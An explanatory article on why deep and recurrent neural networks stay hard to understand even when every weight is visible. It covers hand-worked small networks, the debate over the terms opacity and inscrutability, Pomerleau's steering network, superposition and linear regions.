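# Inscrutability in deep and recurrent neural networks: why they resist analysis even when every weight is visible

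## What does full access to a network's weights show?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An automatic procedure sets these numbers from examples. Engineers choose the network's layout and the procedure, but they don't choose the individual weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A network is inscrutable when people can inspect every weight but cannot, with the available methods of analysis, understand how the weights produce its behaviour.

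Some networks, however, are small enough that a reader can follow them from input to output by hand. One of these is a useful starting point because it shows what it would mean to understand a network from its weights.

### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron in such a network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, called the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A common activation function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron has the weights 3 and −1, inputs of 2 and 5 give 6 − 5 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Inputs of 1 and 5 give 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change.

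A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Its weights form a table, or matrix, with one row for each neuron. In a deep network, the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the depth is the number of layers. Without a bend like the one in ReLU at zero, each layer would only scale and add, so a single layer with different weights could compute anything that a stack of a hundred layers could.

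Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a score of how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Unless the designers add something extra, the procedure favours weights that give good outputs, whether or not a person could read them.

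### Recurrence and unrolling

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time. Between items it keeps a list of activations, the hidden state, which Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, describe as a summary, of constant size, of everything in the sequence so far. At each step the network combines the old hidden state with the new item:

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

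Here x_t is the item at step t, and h_t is the hidden state before the network processes that item. The matrix W_hi carries the input to the hidden neurons, and W_hh carries the old hidden state to the new one. When the sequence ends, a third matrix, W_oh, turns the last hidden state into outputs. *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published as test cases for analysis. Its networks trained to find the second-largest number in a sequence have exactly this form.

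The same W_hh and W_hi serve at every step, so the formula describes a loop. Drawing the loop out flat, with one copy of the hidden neurons for each step and each copy feeding the next, shows the order of the calculations. This is called unrolling (some authors write "unfolding"), and it produces a feedforward network, in which numbers travel only from input to output. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on recurrence in vision, states that any recurrent network that runs for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent, in which many connections are exact copies of one another. The equivalence holds for a fixed number of steps. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, notes that the depth of the unrolled network has to match the number of steps the recurrent one runs.

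A recurrent network with few weights can therefore be deep. One of ARC's networks has 16 hidden neurons, takes in ten numbers, and has 272 weights in W_hi and W_hh combined. When unrolled, it has ten layers that all use those same weights. Training also uses the unrolled network. The usual method computes a change for each weight at every step and, according to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), adds up these changes before applying them to the shared weight.

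Most current language models are instead transformers, deep networks that process all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) together. Attention modules move information between positions, and other modules transform the information at each position. To generate text, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one and appends it to the text, and the transformer runs again on the longer text, so its output becomes part of its input.

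### A network small enough to read

ARC's write-up includes a recurrent network that its researchers built by hand, with two hidden neurons and ten weights. It takes in two numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, which for two numbers is the smaller. These are all its weights:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W_hi (input to hidden) | +1 | −1 |
| W_hh (hidden to hidden) | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
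| W_oh (hidden to output) | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 1. The hidden state starts at (0, 0). The first input contributes (3, −3), which ReLU turns into (3, 0). At the second step, W_hh converts (3, 0) into (−3, 3), and the new input adds (1, −1). The sum is (−2, 2), which ReLU turns into (0, 2). Finally, W_oh turns (0, 2) into the outputs (−2, 2). The larger output marks the answer, which is position 1, counting from 0. This is correct, since the number at position 1 is the smaller.

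A few lines of algebra can check the network on every possible pair of inputs, x_0 and x_1. After the first step, the hidden neurons are ReLU(x_0) and ReLU(−x_0). One of these equals the size of x_0 and the other is zero, so subtracting the second from the first gives x_0, whatever its sign. The rows of W_hh do this subtraction in both directions, giving −x_0 and x_0. Adding the second input makes the hidden neurons ReLU(x_1 − x_0) and ReLU(x_0 − x_1). W_oh again subtracts in both directions, giving the outputs x_1 − x_0 and x_0 − x_1. The first output is larger exactly when the first number is smaller, so the network is right on every pair of unequal numbers.

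Several things make these weights easy to read. Each is +1 or −1, so every operation is a plain addition or subtraction, and there are only two steps. The two hidden neurons mirror each other, and the bends that ReLU introduces cancel out. Each neuron's meaning can also be stated in a phrase. After the last step, the first neuron gives the amount, if any, by which the second number exceeds the first, and the other neuron gives the reverse. The weights are also easier to read because people chose them with this calculation in mind. ARC's researchers arrived at them after studying a trained network with the same layout, which has less tidy weights and gets about one in 13,000 pairs wrong.

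### From ten weights to trillions

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 weights. Language models are roughly a billion times larger, and their makers often publish the weights in what is called an "open-weight" release. The French company Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and released its weights later that month. The model has one trillion parameters, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July 2026, as *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported, and it was the largest open-weight release at that time. At one weight per second, a person could read the hand-built network in ten seconds but would need about 89,000 years to read Kimi K3.

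Neither model uses all of these weights to process a single token. Both divide many of their weights into groups called experts, and a small routing component selects a few experts for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its active parameters at 104 billion, and Franzen gives 49 billion for Mistral Large 4. The selection changes from token to token, so an account of the whole model still has to include every expert.

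Networks have also grown deeper. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean language model with 688 billion parameters in 61 layers. The model carries each token's information through those layers as a list of 7,168 numbers, compared with two in the hand-built network.

### What the weights permit, and what they leave out

Someone who has the weights, together with the program code that says how to combine them, can do five things that matter for analysis.

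Researchers can run the network on any input they like, as often as their computers allow. They can also copy it exactly and give two copies the same text except for one word. Any difference in the outputs must then come from that word, provided the researchers also hold fixed any random choice of tokens. They can record every activation. For the hand-built network on the inputs 3 and 1, the complete record is (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 2). For a large language model, the record of a single sentence contains millions of numbers, and researchers can inspect any of them.

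People with full access can also edit the network. Companies and hobbyists do this when they fine-tune an open-weight model by continuing its training on their own examples. Researchers edit a network to learn what its parts do. In ablation, they remove or overwrite a part to see how the network's behaviour changes. Suppose a researcher overwrites the second hidden neuron of the hand-built network with zero after the last step. With inputs of 1 and 3, the outputs are still (2, −2), which is correct. With inputs of 3 and 1, they become (0, 0), a tie. The network now fails when the second number is smaller but still works when it is larger, which is good evidence of what that neuron contributes.

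Finally, analysts can differentiate the network, which means computing how much an output would change if some input, activation or weight changed slightly. With inputs of 3 and 1, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the second output by 0.1, and raising the weight between the second hidden neuron and the second output by 0.01 raises that output by 0.02. Training applies the same calculation to the loss. Analysts use it to find the parts of an input that an output is most sensitive to, such as the pixels in a photograph that most affect its label. Barez and colleagues caution that a map of these pixels does not show how the network represents them internally or uses them from layer to layer.

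None of the five operations produces a statement of what the network will do and why. The run on 3 and 1 fits the rule "pick the smaller number", but it fits "always pick the last number" and "pick whichever number is below 2" equally well. More runs would eliminate the wrong rules, but the algebra established the right one for all pairs at once. That algebra is not written in the ten weights, so somebody had to work it out from them.

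Testing every input is not a workable substitute either. A.X K2 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, which allows about 4.4 quadrillion different three-token texts, and the model accepts texts of more than a hundred thousand tokens. Tests on a sample are still very useful because they show what a model does in the cases that someone thought to try. They can confirm that a capability is present but, as Barez and colleagues point out, cannot verify that one is absent. A developer needs evidence of absence to rule out a dangerous behaviour.

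The files also leave out most of the network's training history. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Such a recipe would help explain where a behaviour came from, but not how the network's weights produce it.

Researchers who try to write such an account for a larger network rarely describe it weight by weight. Instead, they look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons, it often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations (a particular blend of many neurons). A circuit is a part of the network that researchers say carries out a particular computation, such as comparing two numbers.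 In the hand-built network, the amount by which the first number exceeds the second is a feature with its own neuron, and the entire network is the circuit that compares them.

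## What does "inscrutable" mean, and how does it differ from "opaque"?

If a bank uses a secret formula to reject a loan application, the applicant does not know how it reached the decision. A researcher who has downloaded all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 but cannot make sense of them does not know why it chose a particular word either. People use words such as "opaque" and "black box" for both situations, although disclosure would help only the applicant.

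Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguished three reasons people may fail to understand an algorithm. Its owner may keep it secret, or the people it affects may lack the technical training to read it. The third reason is a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises over many variables at once, and the way humans reason.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), a law-review article, starts from Burrell's list and distinguishes four problems. The first is secrecy. People may not know that a scoring system exists, or they may know that it exists but not how it works. Selbst and Barocas use the word "opacity" only for the latter. A firm may withhold the details to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The second problem is the need for expertise, since published source code is of little use to someone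 who cannot program. Neither problem is unique to machine learning, because a human official can also apply secret rules and a tax code also takes training to read.

Selbst and Barocas call the third problem inscrutability. A model is inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection", even by an expert who has access to the whole model.

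Their fourth problem, nonintuitiveness, arises when people can read a rule but cannot see why it should hold. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which a marketer decides which shoes to advertise to people from the fruit they eat for breakfast. That rule fits on one line, so it is not inscrutable, but it is hard to explain. A network can present both problems. Researchers might extract a readable rule from the weights and then have to study the training data, or the world, to find out why the rule works.

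### Can a person run the model in their head?

Selbst and Barocas treat a model as inscrutable when it is too complex for people to simulate mentally by working out how it would turn inputs into outputs. They take this test, known as simulatability, from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). In its strict form, a person given the input and the parameters must be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Selbst and Barocas also allow for partial simulation, in which someone knows how certain inputs affect the output but cannot work out every case. They regard the test as a minimum, because a person who can predict a model's behaviour may still not know the reasons for it.

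The hand-built network with ten weights passes easily. ARC's network with 16 hidden neurons needs 2,880 multiplications to process ten numbers: 272 at each of the ten steps and 160 for the outputs. A person working with pencil and paper at ten seconds per multiplication would need eight hours. Kimi K3 needs roughly one multiplication for each of its 104 billion active parameters, so a person doing one per second would take about 3,300 years to process a single token. Few people would call 3,300 years a reasonable time, though they could disagree about eight hours. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective but argues that the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

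The test does not favour any type of model. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough variables, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a flowchart of questions) may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. Someone can follow one case from the top of a large tree to an answer in a minute, even if reading all the branches would take a year, so the two need to be measured separately. Similarly, Kimi K3 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

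Taken literally, though, stepping through the calculations is a poor measure of understanding. After eight hours of multiplication, a person has one correct output and perhaps no idea what the network would do with the next ten numbers. A better measure is whether the person can, as Selbst and Barocas put it, play out the model's behaviour under different circumstances. Lipton has a separate criterion, decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Selbst and Barocas touch on this in a footnote, accepting that a model may also be hard to understand because it has learned features with no equivalent in human thought. They set the point aside because in credit models experts usually choose the features, such as length of employment. Deep networks learn their own features, so this difficulty is central to understanding them.

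Selbst and Barocas also name four mathematical properties that affect how easily people can simulate a model:

- **Linearity.** The output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. If £1,000 of extra income adds two points to a credit score, it does so at every level of income.
- **Monotonicity.** More of an input always pushes the output in the same direction, though perhaps not at a steady rate.
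- **Continuity.** A small change in an input never makes the output jump.
- **Dimensionality.** This is the number of variables. People can draw a graph of two or three, but not of thousands.

A deep network typically lacks the first two properties and has very many dimensions. Its continuity helps only partly. ReLU is continuous, so the outputs of a ReLU network change continuously, but a tiny change can still alter which output is largest and therefore the network's answer.

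### Two scorecards and two language models

The difference between the terms is easier to see by comparing a lender's scorecard, which adds up points for five facts about an applicant, with a language model that has a trillion weights.

| System | Opaque to an outsider? | Inscrutable? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scorecard | Yes | No |
| Published scorecard | No | No |
| Closed language model | Yes | Yes |
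| Open-weight language model | No, as far as the weights go | Yes |

If the lender publishes the secret scorecard, applicants can work out their own scores. Publishing the weights of a closed model lets outsiders run, edit and study it, but they will find it as inscrutable as the developer's own engineers do, even though it was never opaque to those engineers.

Access can also be partial. If a developer publishes the weights but not the training-data recipe, the model's training stays at least partly opaque.

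### What philosophers mean by "epistemic opacity"

Many authors call both conditions "opaque". Burrell uses "opacity" for all three problems on the original list, and Lipton informally defines transparency as the opposite of opacity or "blackbox-ness". So when a writer calls a neural network opaque, it helps to check whether publishing the weights would solve the problem the writer has in mind.

Philosophers took up the word from Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in science. In a 2004 book, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes, Humphreys called simulations "epistemically opaque" because most of their steps are not open to direct inspection and verification ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replaced this with two definitions:

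- A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if X is missing at least one piece of relevant knowledge about it at that time.
- It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X, being the kind of creature X is, could never have all of that knowledge.

What counts as relevant varies. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to write down.

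The first definition applies whatever the reason for X's ignorance, so it covers both the secret scorecard and the open-weight model. The second is closer to inscrutability and excludes the scorecard, because an applicant could learn its five rules in a minute. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. The same reasoning applies to Kimi K3.

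Both definitions are relative to a person, and the first is also relative to a time. San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and ordinary epistemic opacity can shrink or vanish as someone learns. Essential opacity is the minimum that a person with given abilities can reach. Inscrutability likewise depends on the people studying a network and their methods, as well as on the network itself. When ARC's researchers studied their trained two-neuron network, their understanding improved while its weights stayed the same.

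### Which property of a network is responsible?

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tries to identify what makes neural networks hard to understand, which Humphreys's definitions do not do. He begins by distinguishing two conditions. A network is "inference-opaque" when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is "training-opaque" when they cannot say how its training data led to its parameters. Inference-opacity is close to what Selbst and Barocas call inscrutability.

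Søgaard then examines five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity, adding one at a time to a model that people already find easy to understand and asking whether the model becomes opaque. The starting models are a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence and combines the evidence.

| Property | Meaning | What it is enough to cause, according to Søgaard |
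|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Inference-opacity |
| Continuity | Calculation with continuous quantities instead of discrete symbols | Neither |
| Nonlinearity | Bends such as the one in ReLU | Neither |
| Instrumentality | Internal parts with no assigned meaning | Neither |
| Incrementality | Training on small batches, in an order that affects the result | Training-opacity |

Small decision trees are already nonlinear, and people follow them easily. Søgaard also combines two nonlinear functions into one that a reader can check by hand. It gives x when x is at most 15, 4x + 3 when x is between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that. A hidden neuron that combines two inputs and has no assigned meaning is no stranger than the concept of mass, which combines volume and density.

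Size is a separate obstacle to understanding. A classifier that judges a 50-word film review might weigh four positive words against two negative ones, and a person can keep all six in mind. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter soon exceeds what anyone can hold in short-term memory, even though the classifier still treats each word separately.

Training-opacity, by contrast, can affect a network with only two parameters, because thousands of examples may have adjusted each one in an order that nobody recorded. Søgaard uses a thought experiment to show that this history cannot be the source of inference-opacity. By a very unlikely coincidence, one network's random initial weights could be identical to the weights of a fully trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one has never been trained.

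*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes "prediction opacity" from "learning opacity". It attributes learning opacity to feedback and to sensitivity to context and starting conditions, and suggests that progress on it would probably help with prediction opacity too. This is compatible with Søgaard's thought experiment, because a record of training may give an analyst clues even though it does not change what the final weights compute.

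Søgaard considers the objection that the five properties together make networks opaque. Søgaard replies that many networks lack one or more of these properties, and that the literature seems to contain no small model that is inference-opaque. Søgaard therefore proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no such model exists. A network of a few hundred weights that experts had tried and failed to explain would count against this hypothesis.

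The claim that size alone makes a network inscrutable looks too strong. A neuron with a billion inputs, a weight of 1 on each, and no ReLU has a billion parameters, but one sentence explains it completely, because it just adds up its inputs. A network is hard to understand when it has many weights that no short description covers. Søgaard grants that a few inputs sometimes account for a large model's decisions, but replies that often no such shortcut exists. That is plausible for language models, but it makes the lack of a shortcut part of the cause. Selbst and Barocas's definition, which mentions interdependent rules, captures this better than a parameter count does.

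### Inscrutable in practice and in principle

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice when it has too many nodes, weights and connections for even competent people to understand. It is opaque in principle when no human, whether user or developer, is in a position to understand it. The paper holds that machine-learning systems are highly opaque in practice and often also opaque in principle, because they form their own models of the patterns in their data.

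A network is harder to explain when nobody chose its weights, but that does not make it impossible to explain. Nobody chose the weights of ARC's trained two-neuron network, yet researchers learned enough from it to build a tidier version by hand.

A more serious argument comes from a 2017 article, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), in which Alvarado and Humphreys observe that some computer representations have features that match no familiar linguistic concept. They ask whether some of these might be "permanently unknowable". Humphreys later described deep networks as having "representational opacity". But such features may only need new names. Humphreys's own 2008 article notes that some simulations produce large-scale patterns for which scientists have to introduce new descriptions.

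The phrase "in principle" can also mislead in the opposite direction. Humphreys criticises a philosopher who had written that, in principle, people could work out everything in a simulation without computers. A person could also, in principle, compute one token of Kimi K3's output in 3,300 years, but that doesn't help anyone analyse the model. Better mathematics might help. Humphreys argues that an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only simulate would remove the opacity between a model and its application. The algebra that settled the ten-weight network for every pair of inputs is a small example of such a shortcut.

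Calling a particular network "inscrutable" normally means that people can't understand it in practice with current methods, so a new method could make the description out of date. Showing that a network can't be understood even in principle would require a proof, and the formal results on the difficulty of analysis address how much computation it takes to answer specific questions about networks.

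### Kroll's objection

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build each system for a purpose, choose one design over others and have reasons for thinking it fit for use. Knowing these things explains something important about the system, and observers can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll thinks critics who call a system inscrutable focus on how it works internally when they should examine the people who decided to use it.

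One of Kroll's examples is COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what later happened and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Such an audit can uncover a serious problem without explaining how the system calculates its scores.

Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, but calls this barrier illusory because using such a system is a choice. If a system's controllers deploy inadequate technology and it causes bad outcomes, Kroll calls that "malpractice". Kroll also rejects complexity as an excuse, since aviation systems are complex and still come with robust guarantees.

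The comparison with aviation exposes a weakness in the argument. Aircraft engineers start with properties that must always hold, such as a control surface responding to the pilot. They derive requirements from these properties, such as a second actuator in case the first fails, so a reviewer can trace the part to a reason. A neural network's developers design its training but do not choose its weights, so no design document can explain why a particular weight is 0.03. The network's purpose cannot explain the weight either, because training on the same data in a different order can produce a different network. A general-purpose language model also has no single purpose to check the weight against.

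Measuring a network's behavior partly makes up for not understanding how it works. Since ARC's trained two-neuron network fails on about one pair in 13,000, a test on 1,000 random pairs would find no mistake about 93 times in 100. A much larger test would reveal the errors, and for a network this small it would take little compute. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Kroll acknowledges that audits cannot guarantee a complete picture of a system's mechanism.

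Kroll's argument therefore refutes the claim that nothing useful can be known about such systems. Selbst and Barocas make a narrower claim, about the rules a model uses to reach its decisions. A network can be inscrutable in their sense even when its purpose is clear and its error rate is well measured. Kroll's charge of malpractice depends on this possibility, because part of the fault is deploying a system that its controllers do not understand. Kroll also holds that careful validation often matters more than knowing the mechanism, but this concerns what people need in order to trust a system, and it could be true of a network that remains inscrutable.

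## Why does knowing every weight not explain the behaviour?

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a vehicle by copying how he steered in response to camera images. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the vehicle was driving itself towards a bridge when it swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He could inspect every weight, but he found the cause only after testing the network extensively on different images. It had been using grassy roadsides as a guide to the road's direction, and the bridge disrupted this.

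The ALVINN network was tiny by current standards. In lecture slides of the same name, Waibel counts 3,994 weights, which connect 960 pixels to four hidden neurons and those neurons to 30 outputs. Each output stands for a steering direction.

A network's weights can show which inputs affect its output without explaining why those inputs matter. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, describes a steering network trained on less than two miles of highway. Grass grew along the left side of the whole stretch and appeared as a dark triangle in the corner of each image. The triangle was larger when the vehicle was further left and needed to turn more to the right, so the network learned to rely on it. On 32 test images that showed a guardrail instead of grass, the average steering error was more than double the error on the full test set. A diagram of the weights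 showed large values for the pixels in the upper corners, but Pomerleau had to look at the training images to explain why those pixels mattered.

He then added artificial objects to the training images, mostly near the edges, so that the grass was no longer a reliable guide. After that, the network steered about as well with guardrails as without them. Random speckle had made the steering worse because it hid the lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible.

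Pomerleau held that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and his analysis supports this for networks of that size. But he could draw each hidden neuron's weights as a picture and look for the shape of a road because the neuron had one weight per pixel, which is not true of most networks. Even these pictures could mislead. When he trained a network on a road with no left turns, its weight diagram showed nothing obviously wrong. He found the problem by feeding in roads at many positions and angles and seeing that the network strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road called for a left turn.

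### Neurons with several meanings

One hidden neuron in Pomerleau's network looked like a detector for a road on the left of the image. It pushed the steering sharply left, but it also responded weakly to a road slightly right of centre and weakly favoured a slight right turn. Another neuron responded to roads on either side of centre and supported a slight turn in either direction, so which way to steer depended on the other neurons.

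In a third case, two of a network's four hidden neurons seemed harmful because they reduced the correct output for almost every road. Pomerleau worked out that they were suppressing incorrect outputs. Nobody could have learned this by studying how each neuron affected the correct output. The network's steering rule was spread across all four neurons and their incoming and outgoing weights, so an analyst could not read it from any single neuron or weight.

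Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the behaviour connected with each of those features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues report that some neurons in the models they studied match a single clear feature, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

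A network can mix features in this way without losing any information. Suppose it has two neurons and must store the strengths of two features, A and B. It could give each feature its own neuron, or it could store A − B in one neuron and A + B in the other, so that both neurons respond to both features. The next layer can still recover the originals, because adding the two activations gives 2A and subtracting the first from the second gives 2B. The features still lie along perpendicular directions, but those directions are at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation like this to show that a polysemantic neuron need not mean that the network has too few neurons for its features.

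Whether features line up with neurons depends partly on the network's design. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages them to line up, according to Elhage and colleagues. Transformers also pass a list of numbers from layer to layer without applying such a function to it. An engineer could rotate that whole list and undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect any one number in the list to mean something by itself.

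Features can also share a neuron by accident. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues found that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. A neuron's random initial weights sometimes favoured several features at once, and training preserved the overlap. Widening a network therefore does not guarantee that its neurons will be easier to interpret.

### More features than neurons

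A network may also need to represent more features than it has neurons. It then cannot give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, because a thousand neurons allow only a thousand such directions. It can still store the extra features along directions that overlap, which is called superposition.

The smallest symmetrical example has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons whose activations can be negative. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The network stores several features at once by adding their directions. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU.

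| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for A, B and C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the overlap produces readings of −0.5 for the other two, which ReLU sets to zero, so the output is exact. With two active features, the output shows the right pair, but each at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel out and the activations are the same as when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading the neurons could distinguish those two cases.

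These errors matter little if the features are rarely active together. Suppose a network uses one neuron for two features, storing one as a positive activation and the other as a negative one. It makes a mistake only when both are active. If each is active independently on one input in 100, this happens on one input in 10,000. If the network stored only one of the features, it would be wrong on one input in 100. Training to reduce the average error will therefore tend to produce the shared neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with those of other features.

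Elhage and colleagues observed this change in small trained networks. They gave each network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

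Larger networks have far more room for this. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that for any ε between 0 and 1, a space of n dimensions has room for at least e^(cε²n) directions with no two overlapping by more than ε, where c is a fixed positive number, so the count grows exponentially with n.

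A standard argument with random directions allows c = 1/4. The language model A.X K2 represents each token with 7,168 numbers, so it has room for only 7,168 exactly perpendicular directions. If overlaps of up to 0.1 are acceptable, the formula gives at least 60 million directions, with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular. Doubling the width would square this minimum.

A network may have room for more directions than it can use, because the small overlaps between them add up when many features are active together. Shi and colleagues report that if one fixed linear calculation has to recover every possible combination of active features, the layer width needed grows almost with the square of the number active at once. Computing with features also takes more space than storing them. For certain families of yes-or-no features, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its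 width, while the number a network of fixed depth can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width.

Analysis is difficult because the weights do not come with a list of directions. In the example with three features, the first neuron rises for A and falls for B and C, while the second does not change for A, rises for B and falls for C. Someone who recorded only those two neurons would have to work out that there were three features and find their directions. In larger models, researchers often estimate the directions with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained on recorded activations.

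It is less certain how much of this happens in large language models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, since rotation and accidents of training can also produce them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons.

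### Bends that multiply with depth

Even a complete list of features would not explain what the network does with them. For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on and passes its sum through, or off and outputs zero. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so one linear formula describes it exactly. The inputs that share a formula form a linear region, and the formula changes when an input crosses into another region.

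In a network with one input, the regions are straight pieces of a graph, and a simple function called the tent map shows how fast they can multiply. It needs two ReLU neurons:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

For x between 0 and 1/2, only the first neuron is on, and T(x) = 2x. Between 1/2 and 1, both are on, and T(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph has two straight pieces, one rising from 0 to 1 and one falling back to 0.

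Suppose a second layer applies T to the output of the first. The second layer bends wherever its input equals 1/2, which happens at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4. With the original bend at x = 1/2, the graph has three bends and four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Thirty layers of two neurons produce 2^30 pieces, or 1,073,741,824, from 60 neurons. A network with a single hidden layer would need more than a billion neurons to produce the same graph, because each neuron can add at most one bend.

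An analyst who tried to explain the 60-neuron network piece by piece could not finish in practice. Testing a million evenly spaced inputs would miss almost all of the pieces, and two inputs about a billionth apart can give outputs of 0 and 1. Yet the network has a short explanation: it folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length, 30 times. The number of pieces therefore determines how long a piece-by-piece explanation would be, but it is a poor guide to whether a better one exists.

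The billion pieces also depend on carefully chosen weights. If the 2 and the 4 in the formula become 1 and 2, the graph of the first layer rises only to 1/2. Its output never goes past the point where the second layer bends, so 30 layers still produce only two pieces.

Networks not tuned in this way have far fewer regions than the maximum. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed in 2019 that, for typical random initial weights, the average number of regions depends on the number of neurons and hardly at all on the number of layers. In their experiments, the count also stayed far below the maximum during training. This weakens the argument that depth alone makes networks unmanageable, but region-by-region analysis is still impractical because the number of regions also rises steeply with the number of inputs, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels.

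### Different weights, same behaviour

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs for every input. In the hand-built network with ten weights, for example, we can double every weight that leads into the first hidden neuron and halve every weight that leads out of it. (The weight from the neuron to itself stays the same, because it does both.) Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, and the halved weights cancel this. With inputs of 3 and 1, the first hidden state changes from (3, 0) to (6, 0), but the outputs are still −2 and 2. Any positive number works in place of 2, so there are infinitely many versions of this network.

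Hidden neurons can also swap positions without changing the network's output, as long as their weights move with them. ARC's network with 16 hidden neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings, so comparing two networks weight by weight is usually pointless. A weight of 0.03 has no meaning until an analyst knows the scale of the neurons it connects.

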